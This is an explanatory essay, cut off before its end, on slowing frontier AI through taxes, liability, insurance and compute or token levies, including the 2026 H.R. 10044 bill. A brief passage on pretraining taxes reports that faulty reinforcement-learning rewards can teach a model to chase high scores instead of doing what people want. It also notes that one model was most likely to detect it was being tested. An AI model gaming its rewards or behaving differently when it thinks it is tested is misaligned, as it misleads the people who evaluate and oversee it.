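# Taxes, liability and other cost-raising measures as ways to slow frontier AI

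## Slowing AI by price instead of by prohibition

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models. A handful of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A training run uses many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and its size is usually measured in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations the chips perform. A government that wants to slow frontier progress can ban runs above a limit, such as 10²⁷ FLOP, or it can keep them legal but make them more expensive, so that companies do fewer of them, make them smaller or delay them.

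If a government limits computing and can enforce the limit, it knows how much computing will take place but not how much value everyone gives up. If it charges for computing instead, it knows the extra cost per unit but has to guess how companies will respond. A company that expects to earn enough will pay. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists this among the main objections to corrective taxes, since firms may treat the tax as a fee and carry on. It also says this can be an advantage, because a ban may be too strong a response to some harms. A ban whose only penalty is a fixed fine also acts as a price, because a rich enough company can decide to pay it.

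### Four ways to raise the cost

Taxes are the most direct of these measures. A tax is a charge on something officials can measure, called the tax base. For AI, the base could be, for example, electricity, profits, compute (the computing power used to build or run AI) or tokens (the small units of text or data by which companies meter and bill AI use). A tax on one good or activity, such as tobacco, is an excise tax. The developer knows the rate in advance and owes the money whether or not its model ever hurts anyone.

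Liability is the legal duty to compensate people for harm. A developer pays damages only after harm happens, so until then they are only an expected cost. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, full liability adds an expected cost of $10 million. A company worth less than $100 billion has reason to count less than that, because it cannot pay out more than it owns. The effect also depends on the legal standard. Under a negligence rule, the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, so a developer can take the precautions that courts expect and then train as many models as it likes. Under strict liability, the developer pays however careful it was, so every risky model adds to its expected costs.

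Compulsory insurance turns that distant cost into an annual one. The law requires the developer to hold a policy, and the insurer charges a premium that ought to be higher for riskier developers. This depends on insurers being able to estimate the risk and survive the loss. According to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe.

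The last instrument is required safety spending. A law could make developers spend a fixed sum, or a share of their research budgets, on testing, security or safety research. As with a tax, the cost is certain and comes in advance, but the money stays inside the company and funds work the company may want anyway. A developer that already spends the required amount pays nothing extra.

### Pigou and the price of harm

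The case for pricing harm goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 used industrial smoke as one of his examples. A factory owner pays for coal and labor but not for the soot that the neighbors put up with. Economists now call this kind of uncompensated harm an externality. Because the owner ignores it, the factory makes more smoke than it would if the owner had to pay for the harm. A Pigouvian tax corrects this by charging the owner for the harm that each additional unit of smoke does to other people.

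Such a tax would allow some AI development, just as it allows some smoke. If a training run carries an expected harm to outsiders of $500 million and the developer expects a profit of $2 billion, the developer pays the $500 million tax and trains the model, which is the right decision on Pigou's reasoning. If the expected harm is $3 billion, the developer drops the run. How much a correct Pigouvian tax slows AI therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the harm, which someone has to estimate. Faivre and Cen point out that this is hard even for familiar externalities. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no past losses to count, and informed people disagree enormously. Liability has an advantage here, at least in theory, because a court measures the damage afterwards and no legislature has to estimate it in advance.

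### When a tax works better than a cap

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman examined when a planner should set a price and when a quantity. If the planner knows everything, the choice makes no difference, because for every cap there is a tax that leads to the same result. The choice matters when the planner must set the price or quantity before learning what compliance will cost, and cannot change it for a while.

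The argument is about a good that the planner wants more of, such as clean air. For AI, that good is restraint, meaning compute that developers give up. Its benefit is the harm avoided, and its cost is what developers and their customers lose.

In an example with invented numbers, developers plan to use ten units of training compute next year. Giving up a unit costs them $1 billion more for every unit they have already given up. The government does not know the starting cost, which is equally likely to be zero or $4 billion. After six units of cuts, further cutting therefore costs either $6 billion or $10 billion a unit, $8 billion on average.

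The government considers a cap of four units and a tax of $8 billion per unit. Under the cap, developers use four units whatever happens. Under the tax, they cut until further cuts would cost more than $8 billion a unit. They end up using two units if restraint turns out cheap and six if it turns out expensive. Which policy is better depends on how the harm grows:

| How harm grows with compute | Average loss under the tax | Average loss under the cap |
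|---|---|---|
| Evenly: each unit does $8 billion of harm | none | $2 billion |
| Steeply: $8 billion a unit at four units, and $3 billion more or less for each unit above or below | $4.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

The loss is the shortfall from what a government with full knowledge would have achieved. With even harm, the tax equals the harm from each unit of compute, so developers choose the right amount. With steep harm, the tax is too low when restraint is expensive. Developers then use six units, at which point the marginal harm is $14 billion a unit and the tax is only $8 billion.

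Weitzman's general result, for curves that are roughly straight in the relevant range, is

Δ = σ² (B″ + C″) / 2(C″)²

where Δ is the advantage of the price over the quantity, σ² is the variance of the marginal cost (how unsure the planner is about it), C″ is the slope of the marginal cost and B″ the slope of the marginal benefit, which is zero or negative. In the example σ² is 4, C″ is 1 and B″ is either 0 or −3, and the formula gives $2 billion in favor of the tax and $4 billion in favor of the cap, matching the table. The cap wins whenever marginal harm is steeper than marginal cost. More uncertainty about cost does not change the winner. It only raises the stakes.

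Uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula because it hurts both policies equally, so "nobody knows how dangerous AI is" does not by itself favor a cap over a tax. Weitzman notes an exception in a footnote. If the cost and benefit of restraint tend to be high at the same time, the cap becomes more attractive relative to the tax. AI plausibly fits this exception, since a breakthrough that makes the next model more profitable makes restraint more expensive, and the same new abilities may make the model more dangerous. A tax rate fixed before the breakthrough would then do the least to slow developers when slowing them was most valuable.

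*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a June 2026 essay by the Substack writer felipecalerof, distinguishes harms from AI that rise steeply from those that rise gradually. Catastrophic misuse and loss of control either happen or do not, which favors a hard cap, while unemployment grows more or less smoothly with the amount of AI in use, which favors a tax. For catastrophic risk, the essay proposes a hard cap on the compute that companies use for research and development, with a progressive tax below it. That follows from Weitzman as long as somebody knows roughly how much compute is dangerous. If the danger could begin anywhere across a wide range of compute, the *expected* harm rises gradually over that range, and the case for a cap gets weaker.

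Other parts of Weitzman's analysis favor caps. Prices work best with many producers whose costs vary independently, because the producers who can cut back most cheaply then do most of the cutting. Frontier AI has few producers, and they use similar technology. Emergencies also favor setting quantities. Weitzman's example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights, where offering a price and waiting to see how many planes turn up could end in disaster. However, the choice between prices and quantities matters less if the planner can keep adjusting the number. Felipecalerof therefore wants rates and caps that officials can change as evidence comes in, though most legislatures would find that difficult.

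### Who pays, and how much they respond

The effect of a charge on quantity depends on the price elasticity, the percentage change in quantity that follows a one percent change in price. The incidence of a charge describes who finally bears it, which can be someone other than whoever sends the money to the government. Pass-through is the share of a cost increase that a seller recovers through higher prices.

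Suppose a tax adds $10 to the cost of providing an AI service that sells for $100. If the seller raises the price to $107, the customer bears $7 of the tax and the seller bears $3, so pass-through is 70 percent. If the elasticity of demand is −0.5, the 7 percent price rise cuts sales by 3.5 percent.

Faivre and Cen observe that a corrective tax can still work when developers pass it on to customers, since the higher price is often what reduces demand. This is right for harms that come from using AI, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to slow frontier development. A cost that customers bear reduces the next training run only indirectly, through any revenue the developer loses, and in this example the developer loses fairly little.

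### The spending that a measure has to move

Any such measure has to work against very large sums. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta build much of the computing capacity that AI runs on, and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the capital spending that they forecast for 2026 as of late October:

| Company | 2026 capital spending |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion |
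| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

AI is driving the growth in this spending, though some of it goes to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

The developers' revenue is smaller and has grown faster. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter and had reached an annualized rate of about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). An annualized rate, or run rate, projects recent sales over twelve months. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). That was no higher than two months earlier, and the company's quarterly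 performance was nearly 20 percent below its internal projections.

A fixed charge of $1 billion would equal about 0.14 percent of the four companies' capital spending, or four and a half days of Anthropic's sales at the October rate. A charge in proportion to compute could be much larger. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of payments falling due in the twelve months from the end of September, nearly all for computing capacity and what supports it. A 10 percent levy on those payments would cost about $7 billion, or 9 percent of revenue at the October rate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, gives the company's adjusted operating margin for the second quarter as 19 percent, so a levy of that size could take nearly half of that margin. It is less clear whether the levy would reduce the amount of computing, because some of the contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for capacity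 even if it stands idle, which leaves little room to cut back in the first years.

Every measure therefore raises two questions: how much does it reduce the compute developers use or delay their models, and how easily can developers absorb the added cost? They can charge customers more, accept thinner margins, raise money from investors, or find methods that get the same capability from less compute. Charging customers more looks feasible for now. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply, and a seller in that position can raise prices without losing much business. Raising money from investors may be harder. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reported that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left over after operations and capital spending, had swung from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion within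 a year, and that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day after disappointing results.

Slowing AI also conflicts with the reason most lawmakers give for taxing it, which is to raise money for displaced workers. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, an August 2026 commentary for the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel argue that a tax high enough to cut AI use substantially also shrinks its own base, and that one that raises serious money probably slows AI very little. A government that depends on the revenue has a reason to keep the rate low enough that developers continue to pay it.

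A charge at a fixed rate also slows companies less as they grow, because they become willing to pay more for the same compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by late August. A fixed annual charge of $3 billion on the two companies would have fallen from 10 percent of that revenue to under 3 percent.

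## A tax on training and research compute

A tax proportional to compute avoids the weakness of a fixed charge, because the bill grows with the amount of compute used. Legislators would still have to decide which compute to count. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. Research compute also includes experiments, failed runs and the production of training data.

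### Three ways to design the tax

A data tax, an idea from a 2023 hackathon on slowing AI, charges developers according to the size of a model and the amount of data they train it on. The size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. The formula is

Tax = Φ(P, D₂) − Φ(P, D₁), where Φ(P, D) = max[γ × f₁(P) × f₂(D) − A, 0]

P is the number of parameters. D₁ and D₂ are the total bytes of data the model has been trained on before and after the training in question. The price γ can differ between text, images and other data, and A is an allowance that exempts small models. In the simplest version, f₁(P) = P and f₂(D) = D, so the fee is proportional to parameters times data. A developer pays only the difference between the fees for D₂ and D₁, so it saves nothing by adding the data a little at a time.

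Suppose the government wants to collect $1 billion in tax on a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, and sets no allowance. The tax rate γ then has to be 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars. At that rate, the tax on a skin cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images is 73 cents.

A tax on parameters multiplied by training data would be close to a tax on training compute, since the number of operations in pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, is roughly proportional to that product. The product is a less accurate measure of compute for reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, because much of the compute goes into generating the model's own attempts.

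In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz prefers a tax on training runs that rises faster than the model's size, compute and data. If the tax rises with the square of compute, for example, a company that uses ten times the compute pays a hundred times the tax. The aim is to push companies toward smaller models for everyday work. A charge on each use of a finished model could do the opposite, because a company that pays per use wants the most capable model for each payment.

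A steep schedule has two problems that a proportional one avoids. The first is that developers can lower their tax by splitting up a training run. Under the squared tax, ten runs that each use a tenth of the compute owe, in total, a tenth as much as one big run. Developers may not be able to combine ten small models into the equivalent of a good large one, but the tax saved would fund many attempts. The second problem is that the government has to know which size is dangerous. Suppose the fee for a dangerous model is $1 trillion, and someone then finds a way to get the same abilities from half the parameters. A proportional fee would drop to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive, but a very steep one could drop by a factor of a million, to $1 million.

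The data tax and the Mowshowitz tax both leave most of a developer's research untaxed. The final training run uses only about 10 percent of research compute, according to felipecalerof, who therefore proposes taxing all research compute. The 10 percent figure comes from an estimate for one lab in one year, with some support from the accounts of Chinese AI companies. If that share is right, a 100 percent tax on final runs alone would add only about 10 percent to the cost of research compute, and the developer could simply pay it. The developer could also run more untaxed experiments to make the final run cheaper, which would speed up algorithmic progress (improvements in methods that achieve the same capability with less compute). Taxing all research compute would remove the incentive to shift spending to experiments.

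The essay's progressive tax would apply only above a threshold, which spares small companies. A limit on single training runs, separate from the hard cap on a year's research compute, would stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one model. Companies could earn a higher cap with an approved safety case, a documented argument that they can handle faster progress safely. Officials would count operations, including those in failed runs, rather than spending or chip-hours, which felipecalerof thinks are easier to manipulate.

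### How much time a tax buys

A developer's effective compute is the amount of computing it uses multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Both grow every year as developers buy more hardware and improve their algorithms. If hardware grows 4-fold in a year and algorithms become 6 times as efficient, effective compute grows 24-fold. If G is this yearly growth factor, an untaxed developer that starts with effective compute E₀ has E₀ × Gᵀ after T years.

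A tax at rate t multiplies the price of compute by 1 + t. If the price elasticity is e (leaving out its minus sign), the developer buys less by a factor of (1 + t)ᵉ. It then reaches any given level of effective compute d years late, where d is the time that growth needs to make up that factor:

Gᵈ = (1 + t)ᵉ, so d = e × ln(1 + t) / ln(G)

With a 100 percent tax and an elasticity of 1, the developer buys half as much compute. At 24-fold annual growth, it makes up the missing half in ln(2) / ln(24) = 0.22 years, or 2.6 months.

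The 4-fold figure for hardware growth matches the recent growth in Anthropic's compute spending. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at 3-fold and Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. These rates are for dollars spent, so if a dollar also buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, Anthropic's hardware grows 5.6-fold a year and the delay shrinks to 2.4 months.

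Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. The highest here is in the title of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. A commenter objected that the number depends on models such as xAI's Grok 3, whose developers made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute, so that later models could match them cheaply. The table shows the delay for several growth rates, always with an elasticity of 1:

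| Yearly growth of effective compute | 10% tax | 100% tax | 1,000% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-fold (hardware 4, algorithms 3) | 14 days | 3.3 months | 11.6 months |
| 18-fold (hardware 3, algorithms 6) | 12 days | 2.9 months | 10.0 months |
| 24-fold (hardware 4, algorithms 6) | 11 days | 2.6 months | 9.1 months |
| 240-fold (hardware 4, algorithms 60) | 6 days | 1.5 months | 5.3 months |

The growth rate enters the formula only as a logarithm, so making algorithmic progress ten times as large shortens the delay by less than half. Still, the true delays may be toward the low end. The best score on an index combining many AI tests grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. If effective compute sped up to the same degree and the 24-fold figure doesn't reflect this, the delays in that row are about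 twice as long as they should be.

The elasticity is the least certain input, and the delay is proportional to it. An elasticity of 1 means the developer keeps its total spending constant. In that case, a 100 percent tax on all compute would raise about $20 billion a year from Anthropic, which spends at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, and cause a one-time delay of 2.6 months. The elasticity is probably below 1 in the first years because Anthropic has fixed contracts. It could later rise above 1 if investors decide that the next model is no longer worth the price.

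The effect of a tax also depends on who bears it. Chip factories take years to build, so the world's supply of AI chips is nearly fixed in the short run. If governments taxed all AI computing everywhere, chip makers might have to cut their prices until customers bought as many chips as before. The tax would then reduce chip makers' profits and slow AI very little. A tax on research compute alone works better here, because companies can move chips from research to serving customers.

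### Constant taxes, rising taxes and the cost of ideas

A constant tax sets a developer back once. After the first few months, the developer improves at the same rate as an untaxed one. Lowering the growth rate requires a tax that keeps rising quickly. To cut hardware growth from 4-fold to 2-fold a year at an elasticity of 1, the government must double 1 + t every year, where t is the tax rate. The tax is then 100 percent in the first year, 300 percent in the second and 3,100 percent in the fifth, by which time the developer is 13 months behind an untaxed one. Even a tax that stopped hardware growth entirely would leave algorithms improving 6-fold a year, so progress would continue at 56 percent of its old pace.

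All of this assumes that algorithmic progress comes free. In fact researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research compute)⁰·⁴⁵

In this model, halving research compute multiplies the rate of software progress by 0.5⁰·⁴⁵, or 0.73, so algorithms that would have improved 6-fold in a year improve 3.7-fold. The 100 percent tax delays the developer by 2.6 months at the start and by another 1.8 months in every year it stays in force, a total of eight months after three years. A constant tax can therefore lower the growth rate if it covers experiments.

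The effect could be even larger, because AI systems do a growing part of the research and run on the same chips. If all research labor were AI and the tax covered it, halving compute would halve the rate of software progress, and the delay after three years would be about 13 months. But good ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A developer slowed by the tax would have more easy ideas left, so it would gradually make up part of the extra delay.

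Analysts disagree about the extent to which compute limits research. METR, which evaluates AI models, attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration of Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below half, because Anthropic would have expanded its research compute to keep its faster researchers supplied. *My picture of the present in AI* also suggests that compute limits research. It estimates that AI tools make engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because experiments need compute as well as labor.

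Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a quantity limit under which each company could use at most 15 percent of its compute for research that makes models more capable. They think that this limit, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, by about a year. In their illustrative breakdown of a company's compute, such research takes 64 percent. Cutting that to 15 percent with a tax would require a rate of about 330 percent at an elasticity of 1. The simple formula gives a delay of five and a half months for that rate, and Tadepalli's model adds about three months for each year. The total delay reaches about a year after two years, roughly in line with Larsen and Dean's estimate.

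### Why compute thresholds go out of date

A tax that exempts small models needs a size threshold. Two laws on frontier AI safety, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set theirs at 10²⁶ operations for one model. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on how the company's models had improved in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* that Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records. A training tax with the same threshold would have exempted these models.

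Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), guesses that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, were exceptions and were above the line, perhaps at 3 × 10²⁶ operations. But the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports Kaplan's view that a developer might in future remain at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single run.

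Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If algorithms improve 6-fold a year, lowering the threshold ten-fold makes up for ln(10) / ln(6) = 1.3 years of progress, after which legislators have to lower it again. At 60-fold, it makes up for less than seven months. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. This is a fair worry about safety rules, since paperwork can cost a small company as much as a large one. It applies less to a tax on only the operations above the threshold, because a developer just over it owes almost nothing.

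Taxing all of a company's research compute solves part of the problem. A company that trains ten models just under the threshold would owe tax on their combined compute, plus the compute it uses for experiments. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so the tax base would not disappear as single runs get cheaper. But once good methods spread, a follower with a small research budget can reach last year's frontier without owing any tax.

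The tax could instead be based on what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. In Kaplan's data, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3, at 0.876 against 0.902, but scored lower on Anthropic's capability index, at 137 against 149. A tax on low loss would therefore have charged more for the weaker model. Developers could also make the loss look worse without harming the finished product.

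A tax on pretraining alone might make models less safe, because companies would train smaller models and make up for it with more reinforcement learning. Faulty rewards in that phase can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated tests, its smallest recent model had a misalignment score of 3.19 and its largest 2.67, where lower is better. 机器之心 notes that Kaplan considers this preliminary, since the largest model was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested. This possible risk is another reason to tax all computing used in research at the same rate.

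### Moving abroad

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that an American tax would send investment to other countries and do little to slow AI worldwide. Developers are already looking at data center sites in Brazil and Mexico, and the United Arab Emirates wants to attract them too.

A government can tax a company's research compute wherever the data center is, including compute the company rents abroad. Anthropic would then owe the same tax on an experiment in Brazil as on one in Virginia. To avoid the tax, it would have to move the company itself, which is much harder than renting foreign servers.

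Foreign competitors are a bigger difficulty. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. If American developers bought less, others could buy more. A national tax can therefore slow the frontier only by as much as the taxed companies lead their untaxed competitors. If the best untaxed competitor is eight months behind, a tax that delays the leaders by a year slows the frontier by at most eight months, and the leaders lose their lead. By the estimates above, the delay from a 100 percent tax would stay within eight months for about three years, while the delay from a 1,000 percent tax would exceed eight months almost at once. felipecalerof thinks the United States should act alone only if its lead over China grows wide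 enough, and should otherwise wait for an international agreement.

### Splitting and relabeling

Companies could also stay where they are and misreport their computing. A progressive tax gives a company a reason to split into several smaller ones, so the law would have to add up the compute of related firms. A tax on research alone gives it a reason to label research as something else, such as serving customers. Some computing is hard to classify even for an honest company. When a company trains on its customers' conversations, for instance, the computing that produced those conversations has served both the customers and the next model.

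The records needed to check such claims mostly exist, because companies have to ration their chips internally. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Anthropic also says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data.

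Larsen and Dean describe a procedure that a tax office could use. The company logs every job on its chips with the user, the type of chip, the hours and the code or data involved. AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into research that advances capabilities and everything else, and an outside auditor checks the result. In the longer online version of the proposal (Dean and Larsen, 2026), they admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat a basic system of this kind. With stronger auditing, they think the error could stay around 6 percent. They worry most about misclassified research and computing on someone else's machines, because a company can drift into both without an explicit lie. A 6 percent error would cost some revenue but hardly change the delay, which depends on the tax that companies pay on the other 94 percent.

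Mowshowitz adds that training leaves behind a product, so if a company sells a powerful model, officials can ask when the company paid the tax on it. This would not help with models that a company only uses internally, and those may matter most for the speed of research.

### What happens when the tax ends

While a tax holds developers back, chips keep getting better and outside researchers keep publishing. When the tax ends, developers can use these advances all at once, so progress is faster than usual for a while. felipecalerof calls this stored-up progress an overhang and thinks it can make a short slowdown useless or worse. Time is most valuable shortly before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can study nearly dangerous systems and politicians take the risk seriously. A tax that ends too early could make developers rush through that period.

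A tax should lead to less sudden catch-up when it ends than a pause would, because developers who are willing to pay can keep advancing. How much they recover after repeal depends on what caused the delay. In the example with Tadepalli's model, a 100 percent tax puts the developer eight months behind after three years. It recovers 2.6 of those months as soon as it can buy the missing chips. The other five and a half come from discoveries it has not made yet, and it can recover those only by doing the research or by copying someone who has. A slowdown of several years would also reduce orders for chips, so chip makers would learn less from production and improve more slowly. Lowering the tax rate in steps would help with the catch-up that remains.

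### The first dangerous model and the tenth

A proportional tax suits harms that grow in proportion to the taxed activity. A thousand cars, for example, do roughly a thousand times the damage of one. But a tax on each computing operation charges every AI company at the same rate, even though the first to train a frontier model with a new dangerous ability may add a great deal of risk and the tenth to train a similar model adds much less.

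The rate could instead depend on how close a company's models are to the best existing ones. A company training a far weaker model would pay nothing, and the company training the most capable models would pay the most. This ties the tax more closely to the harm, but it lets followers catch up with the leader. felipecalerof sees the same drawback in company-level caps. Several companies at the frontier may take more risks to get ahead of one another than a single company with a large lead would.

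The objection is strongest against the claim that a compute tax makes developers pay for the harm they cause. A government that mainly wants to slow AI development can accept a tax that matches the harm poorly, provided the tax covers the few companies that set the pace.

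## The token tax bill of 2026 and who would pay it

On August 6, 2026, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044). It would tax companies for selling AI, unlike a compute tax, which charges them for building it. Casar is mainly worried about unemployment, and in The American Prospect's *Tax AI, Create Jobs*, he called for an AI tax that would slow job losses and pay for new jobs. But a tax on sales could also slow frontier developers if it takes enough of the money they would otherwise spend on their next models.

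### What the bill taxes

The tax would apply to companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, according to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation. Each year, a covered company would calculate two amounts and pay the larger one:

- 2 percent of the market value of the tokens its models process
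- 3 percent of its revenue from AI services, including certain transactions with affiliated companies

In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar said the bill taxes something besides tokens because companies could avoid a token-only tax by changing what they call a token.

For a company that sells all its tokens at the market price, the revenue charge is always larger. The token charge is larger only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which could happen if a company gives many of them away. Suppose a chatbot company has $10 billion in revenue but processes tokens worth $20 billion, because half of the use is free. It would owe $400 million on its tokens instead of $300 million on its revenue. The token charge might also apply to a developer's own use of its models, including AI agents that help build the next one, and would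 then be a small tax on research. But the bill excludes some research uses and lets the Treasury write the detailed rules.

The rates stay at 2 and 3 percent while unemployment is at or below 5 percent, and rise if it goes higher. The bill measures unemployment by U-4, which counts unemployed people plus those who have given up looking because they think there is no work for them. The rates rise whatever the cause of the unemployment, so a recession that began with a stock market crash would raise the tax just when investors were least willing to fund developers. The Treasury could, however, suspend the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

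Open-weight models need a separate rule, because anyone can download and run them without buying anything. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the company that deploys such a model would pay the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. This rule will be hard to apply. An insurer that installs an open model and lays off 200 claims clerks would clearly owe the tax, but a new insurer that uses the same model and never hires clerks might owe nothing.

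All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department, which would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to create full-time jobs in areas such as child care, health and housing. Annualized revenue is about $81 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI. If all their sales counted, the 3 percent charge would raise $3.9 billion a year from the two companies. If a job costs $80,000 a year in wages and benefits, the money would pay for about 49,000 jobs. A program meant to address mass unemployment would need much higher rates or much higher AI sales.

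Casar's office also argues that the tax would help offset the tax break companies get when they automate a job. An American employer pays a 7.65 percent payroll tax on most wages and no such tax on AI. A company that replaces a worker earning $60,000 a year saves $4,590 in payroll tax. If the replacement AI costs $10,000 a year, a 3 percent tax on it would come to $300. Offsetting the full $4,590 would require a rate of about 46 percent.

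### The Kelly, Cuban and Sanders plans

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill in September that would tax the largest technology companies on digital advertising, "excess profits" and AI use, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). AI use would be measured by the data that the AI generates. The investor Mark Cuban wants a levy per million tokens, an idea mentioned in The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026). If Kelly's tax on AI use is also a fixed amount per unit, both plans would tax the quantity of AI used, unlike H.R. 10044, which would tax its price.

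This difference becomes very large when prices fall. A hypothetical levy of $1 per million tokens would add 10 percent to the price of a model that sells for $10 per million. If competition and better methods bring the price down to 77 cents, the same levy would add 130 percent. A levy that seemed modest when Congress passed it could therefore seriously hold back cheap, high-volume uses of AI without another vote. It would weigh least on the best models, since it would add only 2 percent to a price of $50 per million tokens. That gives customers a reason to switch to a more capable model and buy fewer tokens, which is the problem Mowshowitz saw in charges per use.

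Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a much bigger tax in June, a one-time transfer of half the stock of AI companies to a public fund. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity* reports that it would cover companies with more than $200 million of receipts from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. The tax would not change the cost of producing another token. A company that has handed over half its shares maximizes its profit at the same price and output as before. The next training run is also just as attractive, because the public fund shares its cost as well as its profit.

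The Sanders tax could still slow developers in two indirect ways. Investors who feared a second transfer would demand a higher return before putting in more money. The shares also carry votes, which a government could use to slow development, or just as easily to speed it up if it wanted dividends or a lead over China.

### How buyers and sellers share a tax

Developers would send the tax to the Treasury and pass part of it on to their customers. In a competitive market, the split depends on how strongly sellers and buyers react to price. Let s be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which sellers expand output when the price they receive rises by one percent. Let d be the elasticity of demand, without its minus sign.

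Suppose the tax is t percent of the price and buyers end up paying b percent more. Sellers then keep t − b percent less. Buyers reduce their purchases by d × b percent and sellers reduce their output by s × (t − b) percent. The two have to match, so

d × b = s × (t − b), which gives b = t × s / (s + d)

Buyers therefore bear the share s / (s + d) and sellers bear the rest. The quantity sold falls by t × s × d / (s + d) percent. The table applies this to a 3 percent tax, with invented elasticities:

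| Situation | s | d | Buyers' share | Price rise | Fall in taxed sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are scarce | 0.2 | 1 | 17% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Developers can easily add chips | 5 | 1 | 83% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Developers can easily add chips, and customers can switch to untaxed models | 5 | 4 | 56% | 1.7% | 6.7% |

The side with fewer alternatives pays more of the tax. When chips are scarce, developers have to use their existing capacity, so they pay most of the tax and sales hardly change. Over several years they can adjust how much they build, and most of the tax moves to customers. Sales fall the most in the last row, but much of that drop comes from customers switching to untaxed models, which doesn't reduce AI use.

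A few companies sell the best AI models, and sellers with market power do not follow the formula. For example, a monopolist with a constant cost per token and a straight-line demand curve passes on half of a per-token tax. The scarcity row also assumes that prices have already risen until demand equals supply. Prices had not risen that far at Microsoft in October, so sellers may be able to raise them by 3 percent and still keep every chip busy. But they could do that without the tax too, and they would be better off keeping the extra money than paying it to the Treasury.

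### From the chipmaker to the user

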